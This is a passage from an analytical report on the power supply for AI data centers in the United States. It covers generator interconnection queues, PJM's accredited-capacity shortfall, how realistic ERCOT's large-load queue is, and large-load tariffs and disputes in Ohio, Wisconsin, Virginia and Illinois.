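Plants also have to get through the generator queue. It held 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, far more than the capacity of all the power plants now operating in the United States, according to the American Public Power Association's report on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's July 2026 update. The median project that signed an interconnection agreement in 2025 had requested a connection well over three years earlier. The median time to commercial operation was over five years, compared with less than two for plants finished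 between 2000 and 2007.

Most power plant projects in the queue never operate. Of the capacity that developers requested to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. Works in Progress' withdrawal figure of 72 percent is close to this, so it probably describes power plants too. Developers withdraw more than 40 percent of projects even after signing a connection agreement. In PJM, they have canceled agreements for about 24 GW since 2020, including 13.5 GW of gas plants.

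PJM says that its queue is no longer the main obstacle. About 57 GW of projects have finished their studies and signed or received an agreement, but many are stuck for reasons other than the queue. Permitting accounted for 29 percent of the causes of construction schedule changes that PJM has recorded since 2023. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (August 2026) announced that 715 projects totaling more than 200 GW had entered a new process designed to take one to two years.

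PJM runs the queue, so it has a reason to blame other causes. Its own report says that plants able to start by June 2027 had probably entered the queue between 2015 and 2021. The old process is therefore partly responsible for today's shortage, even if the new one works well. Waits may be getting shorter nationally. Interconnection.fyi found that plants starting operation in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that finished in 2025.

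### How much of a power plant counts

When a plant gets through the queue, planners count only part of its maximum output, called its accredited capacity, toward the region's supply. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* credits nuclear plants with 96 percent of their maximum output, combined-cycle gas plants (which also make power from their exhaust heat) with 75 percent, four-hour batteries with 57 percent and solar panels that follow the sun with 7 percent.

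Suppose developers in PJM build 800 MW of combined-cycle gas, 500 MW of four-hour batteries and 1,000 MW of solar. Their maximum output adds up to 2,300 MW, but PJM would count 955 MW as accredited capacity (600 MW for the gas, 285 MW for the batteries and 70 MW for the solar). That is roughly enough for one 1 GW data center, because in PJM's auction for 2028/29, each extra megawatt of peak demand raised the region's requirement by 0.94 MW of accredited capacity.

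The ratings change every year. A simple gas turbine, which has no equipment to reuse its exhaust heat, was credited with 67 percent of its capacity in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* and 59 percent a year later. A 1,000 MW plant of this kind lost 80 MW of credit without any physical change. The ratings depend on when PJM expects the grid to be under the most strain, and that risk is shifting from summer afternoons toward winter mornings.

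### PJM's 6.5 GW shortfall

Headroom is the capacity a region has left for new customers. Planners calculate it by subtracting peak demand and required reserves from accredited supply. PJM buys most of this supply in an auction, where power plants sell a commitment to be available in a future year. Customers can also sell a commitment to cut their demand when PJM asks. The December 2025 auction covered the year starting in June 2027. The table shows this calculation with PJM's figures.

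| Step | MW |
|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand | 164,579 |
| Peak demand plus a 20 percent reserve | 197,495 |
| The same total as accredited capacity | 152,400 |
| Accredited capacity from the auction | 134,478 |
| Accredited capacity that some utilities provide outside the auction | 11,299 |
| Headroom | −6,623 |

PJM multiplies the second row by 77.2 percent, the average accreditation of its plants, to get the third, with some rounding. It also credited 106.5 MW from customers who reduce their use when prices are high, which brings the official shortfall to 6,517 MW.

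The accredited supply of about 146 GW is below the forecast peak only because of the accreditation discount, which also applies to the requirement. Without the discount, the supply would be about 189 GW, enough to cover the peak with a reserve margin of 14.8 percent. PJM's target is 20 percent, set so that the region would run short on only one day in ten years. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) describes a shortfall against the target as meaning slimmer reserves and more risk, not necessarily an inability to serve customers.

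Data centers account for most of the shortfall. The peak forecast was 5,250 MW higher than in the previous auction, almost entirely because of data centers, according to Utility Dive. That increase raised the requirement by about 4,860 MW, or three-quarters of the shortfall. The 13.5 GW of gas plants that developers canceled after signing agreements would have more than covered the shortfall, even if they were counted at the 59 percent rating for simple turbines.

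A higher price would not have closed the gap in time. The auction reached its price cap, but offers above the cap totaled only about 810 MW, an eighth of the shortfall. The auction also took place 18 months before the year it covered, too late to start and finish a new gas plant. However, PJM argues that the cap discourages long-term investment and encourages plants to sell to neighboring regions.

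The next auction, in July 2026, was 6,831 MW short and brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones. In January 2026, PJM forecast a slightly lower peak than it had a year earlier, which could narrow the gap for 2027. But by 2030, supply could fall short on more than 13 days a year in the worst case of a study for Pennsylvania's utility commission, reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026).

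Gramlich thinks utilities generally don't connect customers they cannot serve reliably, so widespread blackouts are not the most immediate risk. Data centers would instead wait years for full service or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt. If so, a shortage of power plants would mostly delay AI companies rather than cause outages for everyone else.

### Headroom in the rest of the country

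Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues applied the same calculation to each major part of the American grid. They estimate that the country adds about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. That capacity has to serve factories and other new customers as well as data centers. They expect new data centers to need 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. They estimate that headroom is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027.

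SemiAnalysis sells its energy and data center models to investors and companies, and the article advertises them. The estimate relies on forecasts for 40,000 power plants and batteries that outsiders cannot check. The demand forecast is also very high. The 84 GW of data centers in 2030 alone equals more than a third of the growth in summer peak that NERC expects from all customers over ten years, although some of those data centers would use their own power plants.

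NERC's latest long-term assessment, from January 2026, supports the general direction. NERC's chief executive, Robb (2026), told Congress that 13 of the 23 areas it assessed face problems with adequate supply over the next decade. NERC rates an area as high risk if planned resources fall short of its criteria within five years. According to Utility Dive, these areas include PJM, MISO, ERCOT and parts of the Pacific Northwest. The other ten areas assessed did not have supply problems, so the assessment does not show that every region will run out of headroom by 2027.

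Larson (2026) reports in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* that NERC found no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, though analysts called this a reprieve. MISO's outlook has also improved because its planned plants now outpace demand growth, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*.

NERC may be too pessimistic. Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, argue that the risk of a shortage is lower when NERC's assessment is redone with different demand data and a fuller count of future plants and imports from other regions. They wrote the review for four environmental groups, which have campaigned against new fossil-fuel plants. But NERC has good reason to be cautious about unbuilt plants, since so many developers withdraw even after signing an agreement. The shortage is well documented in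 PJM and plausible in several other large regions by 2030. The evidence for a nationwide shortage comes mostly from SemiAnalysis's private model.

### Unused capacity outside peak hours

Critics of the long waits point out that the grid usually has plenty of spare capacity. In 2024, 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time, according to Works in Progress. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found room for 76 GW of new demand, about 10 percent of the national peak, if flexible customers cut their use by 0.25 percent.

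Conventional studies leave out this spare capacity. Grid operators typically compare the room on their lines with a new site's maximum demand during the yearly peak, without considering whether the site could use less power then. Wu and colleagues note that a few congested hours in one place can therefore limit how much firm service a site gets. On this view, much of the wait comes from the demand for firm service, and a data center that accepted some non-firm service could connect sooner.

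This is a strong objection to the headroom calculation, which only concerns the hours of greatest strain, but it is weaker against the other causes of delay. A site without a substation cannot draw power at any hour, and a utility waiting for a transformer won't get it sooner by agreeing to interrupt the customer later. The 76 GW is also a national total, and a developer needs spare capacity on the particular lines that reach its site.

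## How much of the queue for grid connections is real?

Developers have asked to draw about five times as much power from the Texas grid as it has ever delivered at once. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) puts ERCOT's load queue at an estimated 474 GW in early August 2026. The grid's record peak, set on July 22, was 91.1 GW. If developers build most of these sites, the shortages described above will get much worse, but if they don't, planners who treat every request as real will build too much.

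ERCOT's queue is the most useful to examine because ERCOT publishes it by stage and reports how much power connected sites draw. No equivalent national count exists, since most developers apply to individual utilities, which keep their own lists.

### Requests by stage and by year

ERCOT's large-load queue, which covers sites of 75 MW or more, grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By March 2026, ERCOT had received another 137 requests that it had not yet added to the total. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) puts these requests at about 140 GW by 2036, or roughly 1 GW each, a size very few data centers reach today.

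Data centers made up about 390 GW, or 89 percent, of the 438 GW in the Texas queue on May 21, according to slides from ERCOT. That is about thirteen times the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. Texas is very unlikely to build that much by the early 2030s.

The newest full breakdown comes from ERCOT's newsletter for April 2026, when the total was 445.8 GW.

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
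|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Requirements met after the studies | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to draw power, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

ERCOT does not have enough information to begin reviewing most of the requests in the first row. But the row also includes some serious projects, because when ERCOT finds that the grid can serve only part of a request, it moves the rest back to this stage until someone finds a way to connect it or the developer cancels. A 1 GW site approved for 300 MW would still add 700 MW to the first row. The 321 GW therefore includes both vague plans and real demand that the grid cannot yet serve, and the published totals do not separate the two.

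The requested dates are also ambitious. In October 2025, most projects aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028, and 80 of them were larger than 1 GW, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. Texas utilities send ERCOT their own yearly figures, which include large customers they expect to serve. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) reports that these add up to a peak of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. Oncor, which serves the Dallas area, submitted 5 GW for 2026 and 110 GW for 2032, according to the news site Texas Scorecard. The 2032 figure alone exceeds the record peak of the whole Texas grid.

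### Why the total overstates demand

One project can appear in several queues. Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW site and applies to utilities in Texas, Ohio and Georgia to see which can connect it first. Its applications add 1,500 MW to the three queues, and at least 1,000 MW of that will never be built.

Double counting can also happen when every applicant is honest. If an AI company wants a single 1 GW campus, three developers may each secure land and apply for power in the hope of winning the contract. Two of the three projects will probably fail. Checking for repeated company names would not catch this, because the applicants are different companies. ERCOT's status reports sort requests by size, type, location and stage but do not identify duplicates, so nobody can use them to calculate how common duplicates are.

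Other developers apply before they have a tenant, or even land. A place in the queue is valuable when power is scarce, and applying is cheap. Texas's 2025 law sets a minimum study fee of $100,000, which is ten cents per kilowatt for a 1 GW site.

Even a project that goes ahead usually draws less power than it requested, because some of its hardware sits idle and its demand rises in stages. Queue totals include the full request from the start.

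### What the total leaves out

The queue leaves out data centers that generate all their own power and so never ask for a grid connection. A site with its own turbines, like Colossus 2, may apply for a smaller connection than it would otherwise need, so the queue would include only part of its demand.

ERCOT's 75 MW cutoff also excludes smaller sites, which matter little for a single frontier training run but add up in a regional forecast. The queue also leaves out growth from renting sites that already have power. These omissions are probably small compared with the overcount in Texas, though they could matter more as more companies build their own power plants.

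### From requested to expected load

To estimate the real demand in a queue, forecasters usually multiply each request by the probability that the project will be built, the share of its requested power that it will eventually draw, and the fraction of that draw it will have reached in a given year.

Suppose a developer asks for 1,000 MW starting in 2028. A forecaster gives the project a 25 percent chance of being built and expects it to draw 70 percent of its request when complete, and a quarter of that in its first year. The forecast then includes 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.25, or about 44 MW, for 2028, and 175 MW once the site is complete. Under these assumptions the site would eventually draw either 700 MW or nothing, but across many requests the errors should partly cancel out.

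The result depends heavily on the probability that projects at the earliest stage get built, which is the hardest to estimate. If 5 percent of the 321 GW without studies were built, Texas would get about 16 GW of data centers and other large sites. At 10 percent it would get about 32 GW, and that 16 GW difference is larger than everything ERCOT has approved so far.

ERCOT has used several versions of this correction. Its 2025 *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* counted large loads with signed contracts separately from those covered by "officer letters," in which a utility vouches for a customer that has not signed yet. S&P Global reported that ERCOT then reduced the totals based on how earlier officer letters and data centers had turned out, and moved projects back 180 days in the forecast.

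In 2026, ERCOT offered the state's utility commission two ways to adjust the 368 GW figure for 2032, which it had called higher than it expected. One was a historical realization rate. ERCOT would take the computing sites that utilities had expected to start by March 1, 2026, and calculate how many did. This method uses real outcomes, but it counts a project that starts six months late as a failure, the same as a canceled one.

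The other method, which ERCOT recommended and the commission adopted in June, uses the results of ERCOT's new batch study. ERCOT sorts the requests into three groups. Base load covers mature projects with finished studies, and these projects receive all the power they asked for. Studied load covers projects whose share ERCOT still has to determine, and excluded load has to wait for a later batch. The commission told ERCOT to build its forecast on base load, according to ERCOT's June 2026 newsletter.

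This gives base load a probability of 100 percent and everything else zero. The resulting forecast is probably too low for the early 2030s, when some of the studied and excluded projects should be running. It could be too high for the next few years if sites draw much less power than they are approved for.

A rough calculation from ERCOT's published numbers reduces more than 450 GW of requests to about 45 to 65 GW of expected load, or between a tenth and a seventh of the original. ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW of the requests to qualify as base or studied load. Sites that already had approval in July 2026 were drawing about 46 percent of their approved power, which would mean 46 GW if the 100 GW did the same. In April, the highest demand each operating site had ever reached added up to 65 percent of the approved total, which would mean 65 GW.

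This range could be too high, because ERCOT may not grant the studied projects all the power they want. It could also be too low, because sites still ramping up will draw more later and some excluded projects will return in another batch. The estimate also has no date. But 45 GW would be half the current record peak, so even a mostly speculative queue can imply a very large amount of new demand.

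In its July outlook, ERCOT forecasts that demand will double in six years (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*), while the utilities' figures imply a fourfold rise. If the doubling refers to peak demand, demand from all customers would grow by about 91 GW, a third of the 277 GW increase that the utilities' figures imply.

### A test in the summer of 2026

The first year of the forecast can already be compared with actual demand. In April 2026, the utilities' figures implied a peak of about 112 GW that summer. ERCOT's own adjusted range was 90 to 98 GW, according to the Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026). By the end of July, demand had peaked at 91.1 GW, near the bottom of ERCOT's range and 21 GW below the utilities' figure.

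The previous record, from August 2023, was 85.5 GW. The utilities' figures implied an increase of about 26.5 GW, but the actual increase was 5.6 GW, about a fifth of that. Weather affects the peak, so the comparison is only a rough measure of how many projects arrived. Still, the error is striking for figures given only a few months ahead, when most sites due to open that summer should already have been under construction.

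Texas demand is also growing for reasons other than data centers. The July peak was 9.4 GW higher than a year earlier. The large loads that ERCOT tracks drew at most 4.4 GW in total that month, so even if every one of them had been new, they would account for less than half of the increase.

### How much approved load has appeared

The best evidence of how much requested power gets used comes from sites that have finished the connection process. By July 2026, ERCOT had approved sites to draw 9,456 MW. Their individual peaks that month totaled 4,370 MW, according to ERCOT's July operational overview. In March, the peaks totaled 3,883 MW, or 43 percent of the 9,042 MW approved.

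Some approved sites were not operating yet and others were still adding buildings, so these percentages do not mean that half of the approved projects failed. But approved power is a poor estimate of demand in the same year. A forecaster who added all 9,456 MW to the July peak would have overestimated demand by at least 5 GW.

ERCOT's approved total rose by only 414 MW between March and July, or about 100 MW a month. At that rate, it would take almost 18 years to approve the 22 GW of projects that had met the requirements in April. The rate should rise, since sites opening now applied when the queue was much smaller. But it would have to rise many times over for most developers to get power by their requested dates.

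The Texas queue more than doubled between November 2025 and August 2026, despite the stricter entry requirements in the 2025 law, which called for proof of site control along with the study fee. This is weak evidence about whether such requirements work in general, because the state was still writing the detailed rules for part of that period and the minimum fee is so low. By contrast, the queue at the utility AEP Ohio shrank by more than half after a tariff made new data centers pay for most of the power they requested, even if they did not use it.

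On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a more direct test, an audit of every data center in the queue, and paused new data center connections until it was done. Developers have to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community, and the state may deny a connection to those who do not (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about a tenth of the queue, which suggests that most of the other requests were too far from connection for a pause to matter.

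As of August, ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). On September 3, it told utilities which projects it had provisionally accepted into the batch study. Acceptance can depend on passing verification or supplying missing technical data, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). The final list will measure serious demand in Texas better than any earlier total, because developers have to document their projects to stay on it.

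### Using a queue to forecast AI training

A low conversion rate may mean that developers asked for power they never needed, which would make the grid less of an obstacle than the queue suggests, or that they need the power and the grid is holding them back. The consulting firm Ascend Analytics expects that more than 80 percent of new large loads seeking a connection in Texas will have no matching power plants by 2030, according to Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*. If so, many sites would fail or wait even if every request were genuine. It is unclear from the published totals which explanation matters more.

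Frontier training runs could get enough power even if the great majority of requests failed, so the total is also the wrong number for judging whether they will. EPRI forecasts that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. Texas alone had 80 gigawatt-scale projects in its October 2025 queue, and if only one in twenty went ahead, the state would still gain four campuses about as large as the biggest operating today. Projects for leading AI companies are probably more likely than average to go ahead, because they already have a user and the money to build.

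The dates of a few very large sites matter more for such a forecast, and the queue lists only the dates developers requested. It also doesn't distinguish training campuses from those that will serve users, and ERCOT groups customers together in some of its reports to protect their identities. For the next year or two, a forecaster can learn more from satellite images of named campuses than from the queue. The queue is more useful for later years, especially the 22 GW of projects that had met ERCOT's requirements by April, because developers may not have broken ground on some of those sites.

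## What do large-load tariffs require, and do they slow construction?

Most requests in a load queue never become data centers, so a utility risks building lines and power plants for a customer who cancels, leaves early or uses far less power than it requested. Because the utility recovers the cost of a line over decades through the rates of whoever is still connected, other customers then pay whatever the data center doesn't.

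Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for a 1 GW data center, and needs $100 million a year to pay off the investment. If it charges $10 a month per kilowatt of demand, the data center pays $120 million a year at full power, which covers the cost. If the site never draws more than 500 MW, it pays at most $60 million, and the utility has to raise other customers' rates to recover the remaining $40 million or more. If the developer cancels after the lines are built, other customers have to cover the full $100 million a year.

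Utilities call these stranded costs, and large-load tariffs are meant to make the data center pay them. CoBank's *The state of large load rate design*, from a bank that lends to rural utilities, describes a standard pattern in recent tariffs. The tariffs have spread quickly. The public Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs listed 77 tariffs and service rules from 60 utilities in 36 states in early 2026, according to Collier (2026), a director at the Smart Electric Power Alliance, which co-created the database.

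### The usual terms

A large-load tariff applies only to customers above a size cutoff. The cutoff matters most for developers who build in stages, because a campus may not reach a high cutoff until its later buildings open. We Energies, a Wisconsin utility, proposed a cutoff of 500 MW, while the first phase of Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant was expected to need 450 MW (Redman 2026, *Wisconsin Public Service Commission data center hearing draws public outcry*).

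The customer then contracts for a fixed amount of capacity for a fixed term, commonly 12 to 15 years. Large customers pay an energy charge for each kilowatt-hour they use and a demand charge for the highest power they draw in a month. The tariff sets a minimum demand charge, so the customer pays for, say, 85 percent of its contracted capacity even in a month when it draws less.

Most tariffs allow a ramp, in which the contracted capacity rises with the site's demand. A developer might contract for 250 MW in the first year and add 250 MW each year until it reaches 1 GW in the fourth.

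A minimum bill is worth little if the customer goes bankrupt, so utilities ask for collateral, often a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't. A customer who leaves before the contract ends also owes an exit fee, usually equal to a set number of months of minimum bills.

Utilities can require payment for grid upgrades in the tariff or in a separate agreement. The Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) signs a transmission security agreement with each large developer. The developer promises a certain amount of transmission revenue over a period of years and pays the difference if its use brings in less, according to Utility Dive.

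Some tariffs also have a curtailment clause, which makes part of the site's service non-firm. The clause protects other customers from blackouts more than from higher bills. A site that must shut down for 50 hours a year still draws full power the rest of the year, so its demand charge hardly changes.

### A bill for 1 GW

If a site contracts for 1 GW under an 85 percent minimum but draws only 500 MW, the utility bills it for 850 MW. At the $10 charge assumed above, the bill is $8.5 million a month, or $102 million a year, compared with $60 million a year without the minimum. The site pays $17 a month for each kilowatt it uses, and the $102 million covers the $100 million that the utility needs for its lines.

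This is only the charge for wires. A site drawing 500 MW all year uses 4.38 TWh, which would cost about $219 million at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The minimum therefore raises the bill by $42 million, or 15 percent, from about $279 million.

The increase is small compared with what the site costs to build. PowerHouse Hillwood, a joint venture of two real estate developers, plans a 1.8 GW data center in Joliet, Illinois, for $20 billion, or about $11 billion per gigawatt. A minimum bill of $102 million a year is about 0.9 percent of the $11 billion, and the extra $42 million is about 0.4 percent. The $11 billion probably covers buildings, power and cooling but not chips, so both percentages would be lower if chips were included.

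Charges vary a lot between utilities. The energy consulting firm E3's *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (2026) modeled the yearly bill of the same 25 MW data center under five tariffs. The bills differed materially because the tariffs had different demand charges, energy charges, minimum bills and exposure to wholesale prices. Minimum bills are also higher where the utility owns power plants and recovers their cost through the demand charge. At $25 per kilowatt a month, the $11 billion site would owe a minimum of $255 million a year, or 2.3 percent of its capital cost, which is unlikely to make a company cancel the project.

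The same terms are much harder to meet for a developer that has no tenant and has paid only for studies and a land option. If its contracted capacity rises to 1 GW in four equal yearly steps and stays there for eight more years, its minimum bills total about $1.07 billion over the 12 years. If the exit fee is three years of minimum bills, leaving would cost up to $306 million. Few banks would guarantee such sums for a company with no customer, so the terms mainly deter developers who hoped to secure power before finding a tenant.

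### The moratorium in Ohio

The best-documented test is in Ohio. In March 2023, AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility, stopped accepting new data center connections. The pause lasted 28 months, and the utility imposed it without asking the state commission first, according to *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a brief from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes the tariff.

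AEP Ohio applied for a data center tariff in May 2024, and two rival settlements followed that October. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, the Data Center Coalition (an industry group), manufacturers and several power suppliers signed one. AEP Ohio signed the other with Walmart, the staff of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for households. On July 9, 2025, the commission voted 5–0 to adopt the second settlement and told AEP Ohio to lift its moratorium as soon as possible (PUCO, 2025).

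AEP Ohio's tariff covers new data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more. The largest sites must pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity, up from 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys. A sliding scale gives smaller sites more flexibility. Contracts last 12 years, including a four-year ramp, and customers must prove they can afford them (AEP Ohio). Existing data centers are exempt, although the utility's *Data Center Tariff* page for applicants warns this could change in a pending rate case.

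The commission singled out data centers mainly because of risk. In its order, which EPRI quotes, it found that "data centers bring with them systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers do not. A slump in demand for AI could empty many data centers at once, whereas factories that make different products seldom fail together.

The manufacturers asked the commission to reconsider, calling the tariff discriminatory and warning that utilities could use the precedent against other energy-intensive industries (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *Energy Weekly Briefing*, 2025). They also objected that the commission never ruled the moratorium unlawful. The Consumers' Counsel, by contrast, opposed the rival settlement, saying it would have moved more costs onto households (Ohio Consumers' Counsel, *Data Centers in Ohio*, 2026).

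### From 30 GW to 5.6 GW

AEP Ohio usually says that data centers had requested more than 30 GW before the tariff, but its parent company, AEP, gave the figure as 38 GW in slides shown to PJM in September 2025. Developers had to pay a nonrefundable study fee to stay in the queue. Requests for 13.0 GW remained, about a third of the 38 GW (AEP (2025)).

The total has since fallen further. In a February 2026 letter to the commission, AEP Ohio reported that developers had signed contracts for 5,642 MW of the 13,022.7 MW requested at 36 sites. Of the signed total, 4,842 MW is in central Ohio, where most of the requests were. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that these projects are due to start by 2030.

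An AEP Ohio executive told E&E News that the tariff was working as intended by separating real projects from those of "tire kickers" (*Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). The manufacturers say the original numbers were inflated (Evans, in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*). If they are right, many of the requests would have disappeared anyway, so the tariff deserves less credit for the drop but also drove away fewer real projects than the drop suggests.

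The remaining 5.6 GW of signed contracts would still add demand equal to more than half of AEP Ohio's total peak, which has been between 8 and 10.5 GW in recent years. Developers still want to build in Ohio under the new terms.

The manufacturers also dispute how AEP uses the minimum bill in its forecasts. AEP multiplied the 13.0 GW of paid study requests by 85 percent and gave PJM a figure of 11.1 GW. Higher forecasts make PJM buy more capacity, which raises costs for everyone in the region. According to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*, the manufacturers argued that AEP was treating speculative requests as guaranteed and had overstated demand by at least 3.3 GW.

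Their criticism has merit, because a minimum bill determines what a customer pays but is a weak guide to how much power it will draw. In Texas, the sites that ERCOT had approved were drawing less than half of their approved power in July 2026, partly because many were still ramping up. The contracts were also far smaller than AEP's figure, since 85% of the signed 5,642 MW is 4.8 GW, less than half of the 11.1 GW on AEP's slides.

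### Terms in other states

Large-load tariffs differ most in their size cutoffs. The table compares AEP Ohio's terms with those of four other utilities, including Indiana Michigan Power, which serves the New Carlisle campus.

| Utility | Sites covered | Contract length | Main payment terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | 25 MW or more | 12 years, including the ramp | Minimum of up to 85% of contracted demand |
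| Indiana Michigan Power | 70 MW or more at one site | 12 years after a ramp of up to 5 | Minimum of 80% of contracted demand |
| Dominion, Virginia (GS-5 rate) | 25 MW or more, running at a steady load | 14 years | Minimum of 85% for wires and 60% for power plants |
| Evergy, Missouri | 75 MW or more | 12 years | Exit fee of the remaining months' minimum bills, or 12 months' if that is more |
| We Energies, Wisconsin | 100 MW or more | 15 years | Data centers pay for the new power plants that serve them |

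The Virginia terms set a higher minimum charge for wires than for power plants because a line built for one campus is hard to use for anyone else, while a utility can sell a plant's output to other customers or on the wholesale market. A site that contracted for 1 GW with Dominion and drew 500 MW would pay for 850 MW of wires and 600 MW of plants.

Some utilities negotiate contracts with individual customers instead. Entergy's contract with Meta for the Hyperion campus in Louisiana lasts 15 years, and Meta would owe the payments for the remaining months if it left early.

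Wisconsin's state commission tightened We Energies' proposal before approving it in April 2026. It extended the minimum contract to 15 years and lowered the cutoff from 500 MW to 100 MW (Insight on Business, *WE Energies rate request for data centers OK’d*). It also rejected the utility's plan to have other customers pay part of the cost of some new power plants. The commission's chair, Summer Strand, said the plan "opened the door to a lot of risk and uncertainty" for those customers (WisBusiness, *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data center power plant costs*).

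We Energies also argued that customers on the tariff should not be allowed behind-the-meter generation, according to the law firm Fredrikson. Such a ban could slow construction more than a minimum bill does, because on-site turbines are one of the few ways a data center can start running before its grid connection is ready.

### Why consumer advocates want stronger terms

The contracts are much shorter than the life of the equipment. If a utility pays off a $1 billion investment evenly over 40 years, $700 million is still outstanding when a 12-year contract ends. The data center may well stay, and other customers may eventually need the line. If neither happens, households and businesses pay the rest, even if the data center met all the terms of its contract.

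Retail tariffs also miss some of the costs, because federal rules set each utility's share of regional transmission. In their *Joint Post-Hearing Brief* (2025) in the AEP Ohio case, AMP and Buckeye Power, two suppliers to Ohio's municipal and cooperative utilities, argued that neither settlement did enough to keep transmission costs from shifting to others. By May 2026, AEP had asked for higher rates in Ohio, largely to pay for new transmission lines (WYSU, 2026). In July, consumer advocates from five states said FERC's order to PJM failed to address the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

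In 2026, Virginia's State Corporation Commission ordered data centers to pay some transmission costs themselves instead of sharing them with other customers. It gave Dominion until October to propose matching changes to its policies. Microsoft took steps to preserve its right to appeal (DiGangi, 2026, *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*).

The concern in Illinois is that regulators barely examine the agreements between the utility ComEd and data center developers. ComEd expects to spend $3.1 billion connecting data centers, and consumer advocates warn that other customers could end up paying more (Dougherty (2026), in *It’s projected to cost ComEd $3.1B to connect data centers*). FERC has accepted ComEd's agreements with several developers under a legal rule that presumes a contract is reasonable if experienced parties negotiated it freely.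 In a statement attached to one of the orders, a commissioner stressed that FERC had not independently assessed the terms. Other customers bear the risk but were not party to the negotiations. The advocacy group Public Citizen said the orders contained "zero guaranteed protection for consumers" (Public Citizen's *FERC Undermines Trump’s Useless Big Tech Ratepayer Pledge*).

### Microsoft's objections in Wisconsin

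Microsoft has also argued that some terms protect households too little. In August 2026 it challenged five agreements covering the grid work for its Mount Pleasant campus, the site of Fairwater Wisconsin. American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the transmission lines in eastern and central Wisconsin, had negotiated the agreements with its affiliate We Energies. Microsoft said it had no part in the talks.

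According to Utility Dive, Microsoft objected that one agreement sets a minimum transmission charge but has no mechanism to stop We Energies' other customers from paying for the new facilities, and that large customers could pay for them twice. Microsoft also called the early termination fee a windfall for ATC and opposed letting ATC recover costs during construction. Microsoft has signed a White House pledge to pay for the infrastructure its data centers need, and it asked FERC to send the dispute to a settlement judge.

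Microsoft would benefit from lower fees, so its concern for other customers needs some independent support. The Wisconsin commission provided part of it, telling FERC that the agreements improved on past practice but were "far from fully responsive" to what FERC had asked of grid operators. Ratepayer advocates also said the plan fell short (Kiefer (2026), in *Microsoft, ratepayer advocates challenge ATC plan for data center transmission costs*). ATC and We Energies say the agreements keep the costs away from existing customers.

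The most important objection for AI scaling is about timing. Microsoft told FERC that the two companies had no incentive to finish on time because they could change the schedule and the payments if their work ran late (The Center Square). Many large-load tariffs have the same imbalance. The customer owes a minimum bill from an agreed date and an exit fee if it leaves, but the utility usually owes nothing if the transformers arrive two years late.

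### The $1 letter of credit

PowerHouse Hillwood's dispute with ComEd shows that the terms can hold up a project, and that they give little protection when nobody enforces them. In July 2026, ComEd moved to cancel its agreement for the 1.8 GW Joliet site, saying that the application for retail service had been withdrawn and that the developer had not provided the required credit support. PowerHouse said it had no warning, had spent millions of dollars and wanted to go ahead (New Project Media's *ComEd cancels half of first TSA cluster, PowerHouse plans to protest*).

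In August, PowerHouse asked FERC to reject the cancellation and argued that ComEd was abusing its monopoly. It urged FERC to be vigilant because no standard rules yet protect large loads from such behavior. According to PowerHouse, the dispute was over when a security deposit was due. The dispute has also led to a lawsuit.

On September 22, FERC rejected ComEd's cancellation of its contract for the PowerHouse Hillwood data center. Only a $1 letter of credit backed the $20 billion project (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects ComEd’s cancellation of PowerHouse Hillwood data center contract*). If the project had failed after ComEd started building, that letter would have covered almost none of the cost.

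By then, ComEd had moved to cancel four of the first eight agreements it signed with data center developers in late 2025. This suggests that even a signed agreement is weak evidence that a site will be built, at least when the collateral is small or not yet due, so AEP Ohio's 5.6 GW may shrink again.

### Delay, deterrence and faster connections

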